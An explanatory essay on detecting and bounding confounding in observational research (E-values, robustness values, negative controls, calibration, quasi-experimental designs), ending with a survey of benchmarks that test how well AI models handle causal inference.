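*In Praise of Observational Evidence* (Finke, 2026) argues that observational evidence beats randomised trials more often than people think, largely because it is cheap and plentiful. Finke's example is Pierre-Simon Laplace, who in 1781 used birth records to show that the proportion of boys was slightly higher in London than in Paris. Laplace had over 1.93 million births, and few trials could detect such a small difference. Finke is right about the cost and the precision. But Laplace was measuring a difference between two cities,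 not the effect of living in one of them, and a huge sample, even the Facebook study's 7.9 billion observations, doesn't help with estimating an effect.

Finke's case has better support in medicine. *Virtual controls as an alternative to randomized controlled trials* cites a review by Concato and colleagues of 99 studies on five clinical topics, in which the average observational result was very close to the average trial result. But it also cites a 1982 study by Sacks of trials that used past patients as the comparison group. Those patients did worse than the control groups of randomised trials, which made the new treatments look better than they were, and statistical correction did not seem to remove the bias.

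How people come to be exposed matters at least as much as the number of covariates. Imbens and Xu also reanalysed a survey of Massachusetts lottery players, which had been used to study how the size of a prize affected later earnings. The draw was random, but the players who won different amounts still differed somewhat, probably because some had bought more tickets or were more willing to answer the survey. The data included six years of earnings from before the win, and the adjusted estimates showed no effect of the prize on those earnings, a test that the job-training data had failed. Because the prizes were assigned mostly by chance, the covariates had only a small and fairly well understood difference to remove.

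## How can the remaining confounding be detected or bounded?

Adjustment cannot remove a confounder that nobody recorded. An analyst can still calculate how strong such a confounder would have to be to produce the result, or look for signs of it where the exposure can have no effect. Some study designs do not require recording every confounder, but they rely on other assumptions.

### From Cornfield's argument to the E-value

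Cornfield's reply to Fisher used a single ratio, which was how many times as common the gene would have to be among smokers as among non-smokers. But the bias also depends on how much the gene raises the risk of cancer. Ding and VanderWeele (2015), in *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions*, combined the two. Let $R_E$ be how many times as common a hidden confounder is among exposed people as among unexposed people, and $R_D$ the factor by which it multiplies the risk of the outcome. The bias is greatest when every exposed person has the confounder, in which case a share $1/R_E$ of the unexposed have it. If the exposure does nothing, the exposed have $R_D$ times the baseline risk and the unexposed have $1+(R_D-1)/R_E$ times the baseline risk. The ratio between them is

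$$B=\frac{R_D}{1+(R_D-1)/R_E}=\frac{R_E R_D}{R_E+R_D-1}$$

Ding and VanderWeele proved that a confounder of this strength cannot inflate a risk ratio by a factor of more than $B$. The bound also holds for several confounders together, if $R_E$ and $R_D$ are the largest ratios for any combination of the confounders' values. In the invented coffee example, smoking was 1.77 times as common among the heaviest coffee drinkers as among non-drinkers and multiplied the risk of cancer by 10. That gives a bound of 1.64, just above the false risk ratio of 1.61.

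In one large American study from the 1950s, smokers had 10.73 times the lung cancer risk of non-smokers. Cornfield reasoned that a gene that explained this would have to be at least 10.73 times as common among smokers. Ding and VanderWeele's stricter bound implies that a gene that was 10.73 times as common among smokers and also multiplied the risk by 10.73 could produce a risk ratio of at most 5.63. Smoking would still have to raise the risk by a factor of at least 1.91. If the gene's two ratios were equal, each would have to reach 20.95 to explain the whole association.

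VanderWeele and Ding (2017), in *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research*, named this threshold the E-value. For a risk ratio $RR$ above 1, it is

$$\text{E-value}=RR+\sqrt{RR\,(RR-1)}$$

A risk ratio of 1.5 has an E-value of 1.5 + √0.75 = 2.37. For a risk ratio below 1, the analyst first takes the inverse. A hidden confounder could fully account for the association in this example if it were 2.37 times as common among the exposed and multiplied the risk by 2.37. If one of these ratios is smaller than 2.37, the other must be larger. VanderWeele and Ding recommend also calculating an E-value for the end of the confidence interval nearest to 1, and they illustrate both calculations with studies of breastfeeding.

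| Comparison | Risk or odds ratio (95% interval) | E-value, estimate | E-value, interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula feeding and infant death from respiratory infection | 3.9 (1.8 to 8.7) | 7.26 | 3.0 |
| Breastfeeding and childhood leukaemia | 0.80 (0.71 to 0.91) | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Breastfeeding and ovarian cancer in the mother | 0.5 (0.3 to 0.8) | 3.4 | 1.8 |

The leukaemia result is stronger evidence of an association than the ovarian cancer result (its p-value is below 0.001, compared with 0.006), but weaker evidence of causation, because a fairly mild confounder could account for it. The link between formula feeding and infant death is harder to attribute to confounding. That study had not adjusted for the mother's smoking, but even if smoking were twice as common among mothers who used formula and quadrupled the risk of death, adjusting for it would leave a risk ratio of at least 2.43.

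A large E-value shows that weak confounding could not have produced the association by itself, but strong confounding or other kinds of error still could have. The nurses' study of hormone therapy had a relative risk of 0.64, which gives an E-value of 2.5. The trial found a ratio of 1.24, even though that E-value looks moderately reassuring. Part of the error came from when follow-up began, which the E-value does not cover.

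A small E-value doesn't show that confounding explained the result. The formula assumes the worst case, in which everyone exposed has the confounder. If only 20% of them have it, a confounder with both ratios at 2.37 produces a risk ratio of 1.14, well below 1.5.

### The dispute over routine E-values

Ioannidis, Tan and Blum (2019), in *Limitations and misinterpretations of E-values for sensitivity analyses of observational studies*, objected to the routine use of E-values. The E-value rises almost in a straight line with the effect estimate, so it adds no information beyond the estimate itself. There is also no general rule for what counts as a small E-value. They also warned that calculating E-values automatically may give researchers an excuse not to think seriously about confounding.

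*Use of E-values for addressing confounding in observational studies* (Blum, Tan and Ioannidis, 2020) reviewed 87 papers that reported 516 E-values. Researchers concluded that confounding probably threatened any of their main conclusions in only 14 of the papers. The median E-value was 1.82 where they thought confounding unlikely to matter and 1.88 where they thought it likely, so the size of the E-value evidently did not determine their judgments. Only 19 papers compared their E-values with the strength of confounders known in the field.

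In their reply, *Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values*, VanderWeele and Mathur (2020) noted that 52 of the 69 comparison papers, which came from the same journals but had not used E-values, did not discuss unmeasured confounding at all. They agreed that no cut-off for the E-value makes sense. They asked researchers to report the E-value for the confidence interval too, to name the confounders they might have missed, and to compare the E-value with known associations. They also conceded that if a study has several important unmeasured confounders, even a large E-value is little evidence of causation.

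Some published uses of the E-value are wrong. A paper on cannabis and birth defects, *Geotemporospatial and causal inference epidemiological analysis of US survey*, cites a rule that E-values above 1.25 generally indicate causation. An E-value of 1.25 corresponds to a risk ratio of 1.04, so under this rule almost any association would count as causal.

A more technical objection is that the two ratios, $R_E$ and $R_D$, can be very large even when confounding causes little bias. Sjölander and Greenland (2022), in *Are E-values too optimistic or too pessimistic?*, used records of 288,253 Swedish cancer patients to study anti-inflammatory drugs and later psychiatric diagnoses. They treated 14 recorded covariates as the complete set of confounders, then analyzed the data as if these were unmeasured. The risk ratio was 1.24 without adjustment and 1.15 with it, a bias of 7%. Yet $R_E$ was 9.93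 and $R_D$ was 261, because they are maximum ratios over all combinations of the 14 covariates, including very unusual ones. Both ratios were many times larger than the unadjusted estimate's E-value of 1.79, but the confounders explained less than half of the association.

The critics are right that the E-value only restates the risk ratio. It helps when an analyst has a particular confounder in mind and knows roughly how strong it is, as with smoking in the infant deaths example. Without such a comparison, it is of little use. *Using large language models for sensitivity analysis in causal inference* (2026) describes language models that calculate E-values, interpret them and suggest unmeasured confounders. The calculation is easy, and the suggestions are useful only if someone then finds out how strong those confounders are.

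### The robustness value

E-values work best for yes-or-no outcomes and risk ratios, as *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) notes. For linear regression, Cinelli and Hazlett (2020), in *Making sense of sensitivity*, proposed the robustness value. They describe a hidden confounder by two shares of variance. $R_X^2$ is the share of the exposure's variance that the confounder explains after the recorded covariates have explained what they can. $R_Y^2$ is the corresponding share for the outcome, with the exposure also held fixed. If the regression has a standard error $se$ and $df$ degrees of freedom (roughly, the sample size minus the number of coefficients), the bias has the size

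$$|\text{bias}|=se\,\sqrt{df}\,\sqrt{\frac{R_Y^2\,R_X^2}{1-R_X^2}}$$

The robustness value $RV$ is the common value of the two shares at which the bias equals the whole estimate. Setting both shares to $RV$ and dividing by the standard error gives $|t|/\sqrt{df}=RV/\sqrt{1-RV}$, where $t$ is the estimate divided by its standard error. Writing $f$ for $|t|/\sqrt{df}$, the solution is

$$RV=\tfrac12\left(\sqrt{f^4+4f^2}-f^2\right)$$

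With $t=4$ and 1,000 degrees of freedom, $f$ is 0.126 and the robustness value is 0.119. A confounder would have to explain about 12% of the remaining variance of both exposure and outcome to reduce the estimate to zero. With the same $t$ and 100,000 degrees of freedom, 1.3% would be enough. A weak confounder can therefore account for a highly significant result from a huge data set.

Whether 12% is a lot depends on the subject. Cinelli and Hazlett use a survey of refugees from Darfur, Sudan, whose villages the government and its militias had attacked. People injured in the attacks favoured peace more than others from the same village did. The estimate was 0.097 on an index of attitudes, with a robustness value of 13.9% for reducing it to zero and 7.6% for making it statistically insignificant.

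An analyst can judge these numbers by using a measured covariate as a benchmark. Within a village, the attackers knew little about individuals, but they did single out women for sexual violence, so gender is a natural benchmark for how strong a hidden confounder might be. In *sensemakr*, Cinelli, Ferwerda and Hazlett's tutorial for software that does these calculations, a confounder as strong as gender would reduce the estimate from 0.097 to 0.075, and one three times as strong would reduce it to 0.030.

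The choice of benchmark matters a great deal. A confounder only a fifth as strong as a person's village would change the estimate to −0.068. Cinelli and colleagues consider such a confounder unlikely, because village is the most important confounder in the study. The attackers targeted some villages more violently than others, and village explains most of the differences in attitudes towards peace. But the village benchmark is inflated, because the model has 485 village indicators for 1,276 people, and that many indicators would explain about 38% of the variance of pure noise.

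Researchers often benchmark informally by assuming that the hidden confounder explains the same shares of variance in the exposure and the outcome as gender does in the observed data. Cinelli and Hazlett show that this can mislead even if the confounder is unrelated to gender. Researchers estimate gender's share for the outcome with a regression that adjusts for the exposure. Gender and the hidden confounder both affect the exposure, which makes it a collider, so adjusting for it distorts the estimate. Cinelli and Hazlett's method corrects for this.

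No correction can establish that the hidden confounder resembles the measured ones. *How Robust are Robustness Checks?* (2026) repeats a standard caution that bias from observed covariates may not indicate bias from unobserved ones. A high robustness value therefore excludes weak confounders, but ruling out strong ones requires knowledge of how people came to be exposed. Cinelli and Hazlett found that only four of 64 non-experimental causal papers published in three leading political science journals in 2017 included a formal sensitivity analysis.

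### Negative controls

A negative control can reveal actual confounders, whereas a sensitivity analysis concerns hypothetical ones. The analyst repeats the study with an outcome that the exposure cannot affect but the suspected confounders do. Any association must then be bias. The analyst can also keep the original outcome and replace the exposure with one that cannot affect it.

Influenza vaccination in older people is the classic case. Observational studies had found that vaccinated people were much less likely to die in winter. In 2006 Lisa Jackson and colleagues reported that vaccinated older Americans were also much less likely to die before the flu season began, when there was almost no influenza. The gap was wider then than during the season. Healthier people were evidently more likely to get vaccinated, perhaps because people close to death rarely go out for a flu shot. According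 to *Assessing the effectiveness of empirical calibration under different bias scenarios*, Jackson and colleagues also used hospital admission for injury or trauma as a negative control, because a flu vaccine has no plausible effect on injuries.

Later vaccine studies include this check in their design. *Sensitivity analysis for causality in observational studies for regulatory science* describes a study of COVID-19 vaccines in American veterans that looked at infections in the first ten days after vaccination, before a vaccine could work. *Quantifying and Adjusting for Confounding From Health-Seeking Behavior and Health Care Access* changes the exposure instead, relating flu vaccination in 2019–20 to COVID-19 infection in Britain before any COVID-19 vaccine was available. Imbens and Xu used the same logic in their job-training reanalysis when they tested for an "effect" of training on earnings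 from before the training.

A negative control is informative only if it shares the confounders that worry the analyst. *Long-term neurologic outcomes of COVID-19* includes a comparison of people who got a flu vaccine on odd-numbered days with people who got one on even-numbered days. Hardly anything about a person's health influences whether they turn up on the 14th or the 15th. Finding no difference could rule out some errors in the data processing, but it would say nothing about whether people who caught COVID-19 were already less healthy. (The study also had three negative control outcomes, which are more relevant to that worry.)

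Sample size also limits what a control outcome can show about confounding. *Spotlight influenza*, a Finnish study of older people, used hospital admission for respiratory infection outside the flu season as its control outcome. The researchers considered residual confounding unlikely if the adjusted 95% confidence interval for this outcome included 1. An interval of 0.7 to 1.2 would pass, although it is compatible with a bias of 30%. An interval of 0.97 to 1.03 would be much better evidence that little confounding remains.

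When a negative control fails, the analysis is biased, unless the exposure affects the control after all. The strength of the association with the control does not measure the bias in the main estimate, because the same confounder may affect the control outcome, such as injuries, much less than the main outcome, such as deaths. To correct the estimate, researchers need a pair of controls and the further assumptions of proximal causal inference. When a suitable control passes, confounders that affect it are probably not causing much bias, but a confounder that affects only the main outcome could still be present.

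### Empirical calibration

A single negative control can pass or fail by chance, so Martijn Schuemie and colleagues proposed using dozens. As *A curated and standardized adverse drug event resource* explains, the analyst applies the same method to many pairs of drugs and outcomes known to have no causal link. The risk ratios should all be close to 1, so their actual spread shows how much error the method makes with these data. The analyst then compares the result of interest with that spread instead of the theoretical spread.

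Suppose that the logarithms of the risk ratios for the negative controls have a mean of 0.10 and, after allowing for chance, a standard deviation of 0.20. The drug under study has a risk ratio of 1.5, whose logarithm is 0.405, with a standard error of 0.10. The usual test divides 0.405 by 0.10 and gets 4.05, which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.00005. The calibrated test gives

$$z=\frac{0.405-0.10}{\sqrt{0.20^2+0.10^2}}=1.36$$

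with a p-value of about 0.17. A risk ratio of 1.5 is nothing unusual for a method that makes errors of this size.

When Schuemie and colleagues tried this on drug safety studies in 2014, common designs produced statistically significant results for negative controls far more often than the nominal 5%. Calibration brought the rate back to about 5%. Some studies need little correction. In *Comparative safety and effectiveness of alendronate versus raloxifene in women with osteoporosis*, 91% to 96% of the confidence intervals for negative controls included 1, depending on the database, against an expected 95%, so calibration hardly changed the p-values.

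Calibration treats the bias in the estimate of interest as one more draw from the distribution of biases among the controls. This assumption may be wrong for the drug under study. In a comparison of two blood thinners, Schuemie and colleagues used ingrown nails as one of the negative controls. If doctors give one of the drugs to patients at higher risk of bleeding, the estimate for bleeding will be biased, while the estimate for ingrown nails may be fine. Calibration controls the error rate over many questions like the controls, but offers no guarantee about a particular one. With negative controls alone, it can correct only p-values. Correcting confidence intervals also requires positive controls, whose true effects are known and not zero.

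### Designs with other assumptions

Some designs don't require the analyst to record every confounder. Each needs a different assumption instead, except target trial emulation, which keeps unconfoundedness.

| Design | What it deals with | What it assumes in place of unconfoundedness |
|---|---|---|
| Target trial emulation | Errors in timing and in who enters the study | Nothing; unconfoundedness is still necessary |
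| Sibling comparison | Everything that siblings share | Siblings with different exposures do not differ in other causes of the outcome |
| Instrumental variable | Confounders of exposure and outcome | The instrument is as good as random and affects the outcome only through the exposure |
| Mendelian randomisation | The same, with genes as instruments | The genes have no other route to the outcome |
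| Difference-in-differences | Fixed differences between groups | Without the exposure, both groups would have changed by the same amount |

In **target trial emulation**, an analyst writes the protocol of the randomised trial that would answer the question, then copies it as closely as the data allow. This prevents errors such as immortal time bias. Suppose 2,000 patients enter a registry and 100 die in the first six months. Half of the 1,900 survivors then start a useless drug, and 50 people in each half die in the next six months. An analyst who labels everyone as a user or non-user from the first day finds that 50 of 950 users died (5.3%), compared with 150 of 1,050 non-users (14.3%). The drug appears to cut deaths by 63% because users had to survive six months to start it. A target trial would start counting deaths in both groups when the users begin the drug.

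Biases that come from a study's design are common. *Improving reporting of observational studies of interventions* (Hansford, McAuley and Cashin, 2025) cites a review of 200 observational drug studies from 2022, of which 70% had at least one such bias. It also describes the TARGET statement, a 21-item checklist published in 2025 for reporting trial emulations. Researchers following the checklist describe each part of the imagined trial, such as who was eligible and when follow-up began, and how they reproduced it in the data. The checklist was needed because *Reporting of Observational Studies Explicitly Aiming to Emulate Randomized Trials* had found inconsistent reporting in 200 emulations.

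A complete TARGET report describes what a study did, but *Identifying and avoiding design related biases in observational studies* warns against using the checklist to score a study's quality or risk of bias. The RCT-DUPLICATE emulations showed that a good copy of a trial can come close to the trial's result. But if sicker patients tend to get one of the drugs and nobody recorded how sick they were, the estimate remains biased.

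**Sibling comparison.** Children of the same mother share her background and, on average, half of the genetic variation that differs between people. If she smoked in one pregnancy and not in another, comparing the two children removes the confounding from what they share. It doesn't remove confounding from whatever else changed between the pregnancies, perhaps including the reason she quit, and can even increase it. Suppose family background explains 60% of the variance in an exposure, and an unrecorded factor that siblings don't share adds a bias of 0.09 to the ordinary estimate. The sibling comparison discards that 60% of the variance, so the bias grows to 0.09/0.4, or about 0.23.

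Measurement error in the exposure also matters more in sibling comparisons, as it does after ordinary adjustment. If the exposure in this example has a reliability of 0.8, random error shrinks a real effect to 80% of its true size in the whole population, but to 62% between siblings. An association may therefore weaken between siblings because the comparison removes confounding, because measurement error shrinks a real effect, or both. If the association does not weaken, shared background is unlikely to explain it. The comparison also assumes that one sibling's exposure does not affect the other.

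**Instrumental variables.** Adjusting for an instrument, such as the gene in the coffee example, amplifies bias. An analyst can instead use only the variation in exposure that the instrument causes. The economist David Card used distance from a college as an instrument for schooling. Young people who grow up near a college face lower costs and tend to stay in education longer. Suppose they get 0.4 more years of schooling than those who grow up farther away, and later earn 4% more. If the extra schooling is the only reason for the higher earnings, each year of it raises earnings by 4%/0.4 = 10%.

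*An Omitted Variable Bias Framework for Sensitivity Analysis of Instrumental Variables*, by Cinelli and Hazlett, describes two ways that an instrument such as living near a college can fail. It may have confounders of its own, if richer families live near colleges, or it may affect earnings other than through schooling, if colleges bring better jobs to the area. Either bias grows when the difference in earnings is divided by the difference in years of schooling. If people near a college earn 4% more and have 0.4 more years of schooling, but one percentage point of the 4% came from richer families, the estimated effect of a year of schooling would be too high by 1/0.4 = 2.5 points. In the version of Card's study that the paper discusses, the estimate is 13.2% per year of schooling, and a small failure of the assumptions could account for a good part of it. Even a valid instrument gives the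 effect only for people whose schooling depended on the distance, and only if living near a college led nobody to get less schooling.

**Mendelian randomisation** relies on the fact that parents pass on their genes more or less at random, so a gene that makes people drink more coffee resembles a small lifelong experiment. Smoking did not determine who inherited the gene, and lung cancer cannot have changed it. The method's weak point is pleiotropy, where one gene affects several traits. Some variants associated with coffee drinking lie near genes for enzymes that also process chemicals in tobacco smoke, so they could affect lung cancer by a route other than coffee. Researchers often combine many variants and check whether they give similar answers. If they do, side effects of a few variants are unlikely to explain the result, but a side effect shared by most of them still could. Ancestry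 can also confound the comparison, because both gene frequencies and living conditions differ between populations. Comparing siblings reduces this problem.

**Difference-in-differences** compares the change in an exposed group with the change in an unexposed one, so permanent differences between the groups cancel. It assumes parallel trends, meaning that without the exposure both groups would have changed by the same amount. This assumption can fail even when the groups react to events in the same way. Suppose trainees earn $3,000 a year before a useless programme and a comparison group earns $14,000. If a good economy then raises everyone's earnings by 10%, the trainees gain $300 and the others $1,400, so the programme appears to reduce the trainees' earnings by $1,100. Comparing changes in the logarithm of earnings correctly shows no effect.

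Analysts usually check whether the groups' outcomes moved in parallel before the exposure. This check is a kind of negative control, and a clear failure is a good reason to distrust the estimate. Parallel movement before the exposure doesn't guarantee it afterwards, particularly if something else happened at the same time as the exposure. People also tend to enter job training after losing work, when their earnings would often have recovered without it, so the estimated effect of the training includes that recovery.

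### Triangulation

Each of these assumptions can fail, so researchers compare several approaches that would fail for different reasons, which epidemiologists call triangulation. For example, a gene that predisposed people to both smoking and cancer might have explained why smokers got cancer, but not why tobacco tar caused tumours in mice. Triangulation is most convincing when the estimates agree even though their likely biases point in opposite directions.

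Agreement among several methods is stronger evidence of a real effect when their biases are unrelated. Suppose each method finds an association in 90% of cases where the exposure has an effect and, because of bias, in 30% of cases where it has none. One positive result then multiplies the odds of a real effect by 3. Three positive results multiply the odds by 27 if the methods have unrelated biases, but still only by 3 if they share the same bias and always give the same result.

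Regression, matching, weighting and double machine learning on the same covariates can disagree if one of them models the covariates badly, so agreement is some evidence against that problem. It is no evidence against an unrecorded confounder, because all four methods leave that confounding in place. In the Facebook experiments, double machine learning and propensity-score matching both greatly overestimated how well the advertisements worked. A research agent that runs ten such estimators and reports that the result "holds across methods" has tested little besides how it modelled the covariates.

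Different designs can share a bias too. A sibling comparison and a Mendelian randomisation study can both get the size of the effect wrong if they rely on the same questionnaire about drinking and heavy drinkers understate their intake. Designs may also disagree without either being biased, since an instrument gives the effect for the people it influences and a regression gives an average over a wider group. *Relative Bias Under Imperfect Identification in Observational Causal Inference* (2025) extends the robustness value to instruments and proximal inference, so an analyst can compare how large a violation of its assumptions each approach would withstand. An analyst with two conflicting estimates can then ask which of those violations is more plausible and look for data on it.

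## How well do AI systems handle confounding when the answer is known?

Researchers need to know the true effect to grade an agent's causal estimate. Some simulate a world whose causal structure they specify. Others treat a published study's method and estimate as correct.

In a simulated world, every variable has an equation, as in the small linear model with an unobserved common cause. The designers choose which variables the agent sees, so they can hide a confounder and still compute the exact effect of any intervention. But these worlds are simpler than real ones, and designers often scramble the names or roles of the variables so that knowing medicine or economics doesn't help.

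Benchmarks built from published studies use real data, with missing values and ambiguous column names, but the published answers may be wrong. *CauSciBench* (Acharya, Zhang and colleagues, ICML 2026) includes David Card's study of schooling and earnings. Its reference answer is 0.132, or 13.2% per year of schooling, though a small failure of the instrument's assumptions could explain part of that estimate. An agent has to come within 5% of the reference, so one that reported an estimate below that range because it distrusted the instrument would fail. Famous studies are also likely to be in a model's training data, so a good score may reflect memory rather than causal reasoning. *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks* (2025) therefore calls for tests that prevent such leakage.

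Handling confounding well requires choosing methods and covariates that suit the question, carrying out the analysis correctly, and recognizing when something important is missing from the data. The newest models are good at choosing methods but inconsistent at carrying out an investigation. The evidence on whether models recognize what is missing is discouraging, though it comes mostly from slightly older models.

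### Choosing methods and covariates

An early test used the Coronary Drug Project, a trial in men who had survived a heart attack. In the placebo group, mortality was 13.1 percentage points lower among men who took their pills as instructed than among those who did not. Since a placebo should not prevent deaths, the difference was presumably due to confounding. Adjustment in 1980 reduced it only to 9.4 points, but later researchers reduced it to 2.5 with better covariates and methods.

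Huntington-Klein and Murray (2024), in *Do LLMs Act as Repositories of Causal Knowledge?*, asked GPT-4o, o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet which of 172 variables were confounders in this setting. Experts had considered most of them in earlier studies, but 60 were unlikely candidates, such as administrative variables. When they asked separately about each variable's relation to pill-taking and to death, the models' answers implied that 82% to 94% of the variables were confounders. For Claude and o1-preview, the rate was nearly as high among the 60 unlikely candidates as among the experts' choices. The answers also changed with irrelevant details such as the order of the options.

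The scoring explains part of this excess. It counted a variable as a confounder even if the model said the variable was only statistically related to pill-taking and death and caused neither. But the models also did poorly when asked directly whether a variable was a confounder. On that question, Claude and o1-preview chose the unlikely candidates more often than the confounders that experts added in 2016.

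Patel, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Robustness of LLM-Based Causal Inference*, found a similar tendency to infer too many causal links. They tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, gpt-oss-20b, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2. They gave each model the names and descriptions of eight variables about lung disease, without any data, and asked which variables directly cause which. Several models drew an arrow straight from smoking to breathlessness, although in the reference diagram the effect runs through disease. GPT-5.2, the newest model, scored almost perfectly, so the result mainly applies to older models. However, the eight variables are a standard textbook example, which GPT-5.2 may have memorised.

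Tests with real data are harder. *CauSciBench* used over 300 questions to test GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1, GPT-5-mini, o3, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, Qwen3-Next-80B and Grok 4 Fast, all released before 2026. On questions based on published studies, four OpenAI models identified the outcome about 94% of the time and the exposure about 81% of the time, but chose the right covariates only 49% to 55% of the time. GPT-5-mini averaged 54 out of 100 for choosing a method on these questions, compared with 82 on textbook and synthetic data. According to *CauSciBench*, models often default to methods that capture correlation instead of causation.

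*CausalReasoningBenchmark* (Sawarni, Tan and Syrgkanis, 2026) grades the research design separately from the calculation. Its 174 questions come from political science papers and three textbooks. To pass, an agent must choose covariates that include every confounder the design requires and no mediator, collider or other consequence of the exposure. A leading language model named the right kind of design for 81% of the questions but got every detail right for only 38%. Those details include the estimand and the instrument as well as the covariates, so the 38% doesn't measure covariate choice alone.

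*CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) includes questions that the data cannot answer. Each task gives the agent an invented story and a table of data. In one story, a subsidy and subsoil permeability both affect whether farmers irrigate, and irrigation and permeability both affect soil erosion. Nobody recorded permeability, so no set of recorded covariates can remove the confounding. Adjusting for the subsidy, which is an instrument, would amplify it. Whenever the story's causal diagram does not identify the effect, the agent scores only by declining to give an estimate.

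GPT-6 Astra had a pass rate of 96.1% on the right-or-wrong tasks, compared with 81.4% for Claude Opus 4.8, 81.0% for GPT-5.5 and 78.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 68.6%, but the provider's safety filters had blocked some of its answers. Each run had only about 34 of these tasks, so a gap of three points is a single task. GPT-6 Astra's score is still a large improvement on the models of 2024, although the tasks are too different for a direct comparison with the Coronary Drug Project test. However, the agent learns from the story that permeability matters and that nobody measured it, whereas real data sets rarely come with a list of their unrecorded confounders.

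The best evidence that AI systems are strong at research design comes from SnyderBench, which Hall and Myers (2026) describe in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* They asked 19 OpenAI and Anthropic models, from GPT-3.5 to Claude Fable 5.2, to propose causal studies of American politics. Political science PhD candidates and AI graders then compared the proposals with condensed versions of highly cited papers by the political economist James Snyder, without knowing which was which. Graders preferred GPT-4's research designs to Snyder's only 9% of the time, but they preferred those of almost every model released in 2026. The newer models had learned to look for natural experiments, events that assign an exposure almost by chance. The graders still mostly thought that Snyder's papers addressed more valuable questions, though the human graders did not consistently agree on this.

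These proposals were never tested on actual data. The models could also choose their own questions, so they could pick ones with a convenient natural experiment, while an agent that a hospital asks about a particular drug has to answer that question. SnyderBench shows that the newest models can propose a credible design, but not whether they can fix a weak one or recognise when it can't be fixed.

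### Carrying out an investigation

Other tests let the agent run experiments as well as analyse existing data. In *Causal Discovery Bench*, Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026) give each agent a budget for observations and experiments, and ask it to find the direct causes of an outcome among randomly named variables. In the earlier example of training, job level and pay, an experiment that changed training would change pay through job level, so training would look like a direct cause of pay unless the agent also held job level fixed.

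Liu and colleagues tested 13 models, or model settings:

- Claude Sonnet 4.6 (with and without extended thinking), Sonnet 5, Opus 5 and Fable 5.1
- GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra
- Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro
- DeepSeek V4 Pro, Qwen3.7 Plus and Qwen3.8 Max

The design of experiments, rather than inference from the results, accounted for 94.4% of the classified errors, and for 84.5% when effects were nonlinear. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found exactly the right causes in 14 of 15 worlds when given results from experiments that held the other variables fixed, but in only 9 of 15 when the experiments left those variables free to change. The second set of results was also accurate, but it measured total effects, and the model often failed to allow for that.

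The 94.4% figure has two limitations. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made most of the errors, and the classification ignores evidence that an agent bought as observations. These worlds have no hidden confounders, so a regression with the right covariates can identify the causes without an experiment. Liu and colleagues ran such regressions on data the agents had already bought. When they credited the agents with the correct answers from these regressions, the share of errors due to experimental design fell from 94% to 31%. Most of the other errors then counted as failures to use evidence the agents already had.

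On five of the worlds, a scripted regression found the exact set of causes in 296 of 300 trials. Six models found it in a combined 16 of 48 runs, even though they usually had a larger budget. GPT-6 Astra did much better than most models. It ran controlled experiments without being prompted and, in one comparison, found the exact set every time.

*ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) adds hidden causes and misleading records. In the repair half of the benchmark, an agent can change about 25 controls and has 15 experiments to find out why a system, such as a greenhouse or a data centre, is performing badly. A fix counts as working if it achieves at least 90% of the best possible improvement, but the agent passes only if it also explains the cause correctly.

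GPT-6 Astra gave acceptable answers in 43% of worlds, GPT-6.1 Sol in 32% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 17%. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 scored lower. Gemini 3.1 Pro and the open-weight models from DeepSeek, Qwen, Google, OpenAI and Meta all scored below 4%. The table shows how often the three leading models found a working fix in six of the nine kinds of world.

| Why correlations mislead in this world | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol |
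|---|---|---|---|
| A confounded variable looks like a cause | 53% | 61% | 61% |
| A selection process has filtered the records | 58% | 56% | 50% |
| Confounding reverses the apparent direction of the effect | 38% | 56% | 39% |
| The cause is hidden and only one control reaches it | 65% | 83% | 61% |
| Two independent causes each explain part of the loss | 2% | 6% | 0% |
| A treatment helps one subgroup and harms another | 0% | 6% | 0% |

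The figures for the two GPT models rest on six worlds per row, with three runs of each, so small differences mean little.

Confounding is a manageable problem for these agents when they can experiment. A simple script that ranks controls by their correlation with the outcome and then tests them found a working fix in 51% of worlds, compared with 53% for GPT-6 Astra. The correlations were often confounded, but the experiments ruled out many of the bad candidates. GPT-6 Astra tested a relevant control on its own in 94% of worlds and moved it in the helpful direction in 89%, but it tried a fix that worked in only half of its investigations. Its failed attempts usually lacked a second control or the right dose.

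Agents do much better when someone else frames the question. The other half of *ACED* includes simple questions that name the comparison to make, and nine of 17 models answered at least 96% of these correctly in at least one setup. On harder questions with a limit of four turns, Claude Opus 5.5 reached 94%, while GPT-6 Astra scored between 41% and 77% depending on the setup. A model's rank on one causal benchmark is therefore a poor predictor of its rank on another.

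### Noticing what the data leave out

*CausalGame* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents in 14 scenarios that involve selection bias, measurement error and hidden confounders. The agent designs a drone by choosing how well to protect each part. It can study records of earlier flights, most of which cover only drones that survived, and send up to 200 test drones in at most ten batches. It then submits one design, which is used for 1,000 missions, and writes a report explaining its choice. In 13 of the scenarios, the agent wins if at least 75% of the drones survive these missions.

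In the antenna scenario, storms occur on 80% of flights and damage the antenna. A working antenna emits a signal that helps the enemy find the drone, while a drone with a dead antenna is hard to detect. Most of the surviving drones therefore have damaged antennas. The best design gives the antenna no protection, and about 82% of drones built that way survive. A designer who looks only at surviving drones will be tempted to strengthen the antenna because it is so often damaged.

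The antenna starts with 50 points of strength. Each unit of protection prevents 3.5 points of storm damage, up to 80% of the total. If any strength $H$ remains, the probability of detection is the normal risk plus $0.75H/50$. If none remains, it is 30% of the normal risk. Suppose that a storm does 60 points of damage and the normal risk is 20% (invented figures). With no protection, the antenna fails and the risk of detection is 0.3 × 20% = 6%. With the default protection of 10 units, the antenna keeps 50 − 60 + 35 = 25 points, and the risk rises to 20% + 37.5% = 57.5%, almost ten times as high.

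The survivor records have the same flaw as a data set of police shootings. The test flights are better evidence because they also show how many drones were lost. An agent can therefore find the right design by trying low levels of antenna protection, even if it doesn't understand why that design works.

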